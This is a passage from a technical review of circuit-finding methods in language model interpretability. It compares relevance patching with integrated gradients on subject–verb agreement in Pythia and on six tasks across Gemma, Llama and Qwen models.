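The top of the list is stable, including under integrated gradients (IG). The rest depends heavily on how later MLPs are treated, which changes about two thirds of the top 1,024 neurons. Yet either set of 1,024, together with the main heads, accounts for 95% to 99% of the model's agreement behaviour. Many different sets of this size seem to work about equally well, so we can conclude little from finding a particular neuron far down the list.

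Yao and colleagues use relevance patching to find candidates, then test them with two interventions. They measure the effect of both on the agreement gap, the average log-probability difference between the correct and the wrong verb form, which is 3.48 in the unmodified model. For necessity, they replace the circuit's activations with their averages and measure the share of the gap that disappears. For sufficiency, they insert the circuit's activations from the matching sentence with the opposite subject number and measure how far the gap moves toward that sentence's gap.

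The final circuit started with 21 candidates, made up of highly ranked neurons and a few found by another method. Removing three that made little difference left 18 neurons, all of which rank among the top 35 under relevance patching and IG. Ten of them sit at the subject and respond to plural nouns, one head in layer 13 carries the information to the last position, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb.

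Replacing this circuit's activations with averages lowers the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is 78%. Swapping in activations from the opposite sentence moves the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. The same tests on the head and all MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions give a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%. The circuit uses about one in 6,000 of those neurons.

They also tested for missing neurons by leaving the circuit intact and replacing the activations of all other neurons in the same layers and positions with activations from random sentences. The gap was 3.54 when these sentences had the opposite subject number and 3.68 when they had the same number. If relevance patching had missed many important neurons in those layers and positions, the sentences with the opposite number should have lowered the gap much more.

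This check leaves out the neurons at the preposition and a second head in layer 15, both of which carry information about number. It also excludes the first MLP layer at the subject. Averaging that layer raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82, while averaging the sixth barely changed it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first layer may build the representation of number that the circuit then moves.

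### The same circuit on other sentences and during training

The circuit works well on sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to find it. Its sufficiency is 89% and 80% on two kinds of relative clause, 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, and 82% with new subjects. With an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency falls to 42%. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last position may work only when that position comes directly after a noun phrase.

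The circuit is less stable during training, even though the behaviour hardly changes. Pythia-1B reached 99.0% accuracy after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and ended at 94.8%. At step 2,000, it took about 555 subject neurons to reach 50% in both tests. It took 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end, and 18 of the 21 were still among the 31. Over the same period, the main head for carrying number moved from layer 15 to layer 13.

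The main head changed in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs. Eight of the ten runs trained normally and ended with between 6 and 58 subject neurons. The other two had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with 30 and 255. A circuit found in one model therefore may not describe another training run of the same model, or an earlier checkpoint.

### Consistency and specificity across six tasks

Subject–verb agreement is a narrow task with very similar prompts. Li and Subramani tested a wider range of tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They compared their version of relevance patching, which freezes the attention weights, with IG on inputs.

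For each task, they took 1,000 examples and kept the top-scoring 10% of units on each one. They did this once for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once for single neurons. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then measured three things, setting units to zero for the last two and testing accuracy on 200 other examples:

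- Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 80 of an example's 100 units are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 80%.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and mix of unit types, divided by the model's original accuracy. If accuracy is 0.90 originally, 0.80 without the random set and 0.35 without the circuit, necessity is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50.
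- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

This necessity measure subtracts the effect of random removal, unlike the one Yao and colleagues use, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. The table shows medians for reuse and averages for the other two measures, across all models and tasks.

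| Measure | Components, IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of components are similar across prompts but also across tasks, and removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but they vary so much between prompts that the task's circuit covers only a few percent of each prompt's circuit.

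The components shared by all six tasks may explain this. In Llama 3.2 3B, IG found 17 of them, 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head sent an average of 76% of its attention from the last position to the start-of-text token, so it probably does little that is specific to any task.

### Faults that both methods share

The contrast between components and neurons appears with both scoring methods, so the relevance rules cannot cause it. It also remains when Li and Subramani replace activations with averages instead of zeros. For Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the IG experiment with features from sparse autoencoders. Reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, and the two were about equally specific, so switching to features doesn't solve the problem either, at least in this model.

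Low reuse also does not always mean that the scores are wrong, because different prompts may need different neurons, as with the final digits of sums. The indirect object task in Gemma 2 2B is a clearer example. There, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, leaving the name with almost no probability. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the prompt.

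Their procedure may also exaggerate the instability of neuron circuits. They build a separate circuit from each prompt pair, whereas researchers usually average scores over hundreds of prompts before choosing neurons. The top 10% of neurons is also a large set, with at least 22,900 neurons per example, while about 200 were enough for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these neurons probably have tiny scores and are ranked almost arbitrarily. Reuse was also much lower for neurons than for components in smaller circuits, but even the top 1% contains more than 2,000 neurons.

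The two methods also use the same prompt pairs and output score, and both rely on slopes. Li and Subramani don't check either ranking against activation patching, so an error common to both methods would look like a property of the model.

### Faults specific to relevance patching

The two methods differ most in the necessity of component circuits, which is 0.56 for IG and 0.11 for relevance patching. Relevance patching scored lower in all five models, with averages from 0.07 to 0.21, and the difference was just as large when Li and Subramani replaced activations with mean values. The two methods did equally well on neurons, so the problem concerns heads and MLP blocks.

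Part of this difference may come from the test itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the IG circuit for addition contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the relevance patching circuit contains 11. Setting 24 blocks to zero would ruin performance on almost any task, which helps explain why these circuits are not specific. The two remaining blocks are also too few to draw a random set with the same mix of component types, so a fair comparison is impossible. Relevance patching has a similar problem in Llama 3.2 3B, where its addition circuit contains 25 of 28 MLP blocks.

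IG circuits also include more early components. If the first MLP layer matters as much for everything in these models as it does in Pythia-1B, including it would raise necessity without revealing anything about the task.

Frozen attention weights could explain some of the remaining difference, since they hide early components that steer later heads, and the relevance patching circuits lie later in the network. For indirect objects, the top 1% circuit from relevance patching consists entirely of heads in all five models, but Li and Subramani don't say which heads they are.

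Taking the coefficients only from the corrupted prompt could also lower the scores of components that are inactive there.

The methods also select different units for a circuit. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either one. For the same task, the IG and relevance patching circuits have an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two IG circuits for different tasks overlap more (0.56) because they contain mostly the same MLP blocks.

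The agreement on 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B is a much higher overlap, 0.79 on the same scale, but it covers only the top of a ranking averaged over 400 examples of one kind of sentence. In the same model, opening the path through later MLPs reduced the overlap among the top 1,024 neurons to 0.21, close to the values of Li and Subramani. Small circuits of the highest-ranked neurons may therefore be much less sensitive to the scoring method than large ones.

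One could rerun the experiment with relevance passing through the softmax, and separately with coefficients from the clean prompt, to find out how much the relevance rules contribute to the low necessity of component circuits. Neither change requires more passes than the original version. If passing relevance through the softmax raised necessity most for the indirect object task and least for tasks where heads attend to the same positions on both prompts, that would suggest that the frozen attention weights contribute to the low necessity.
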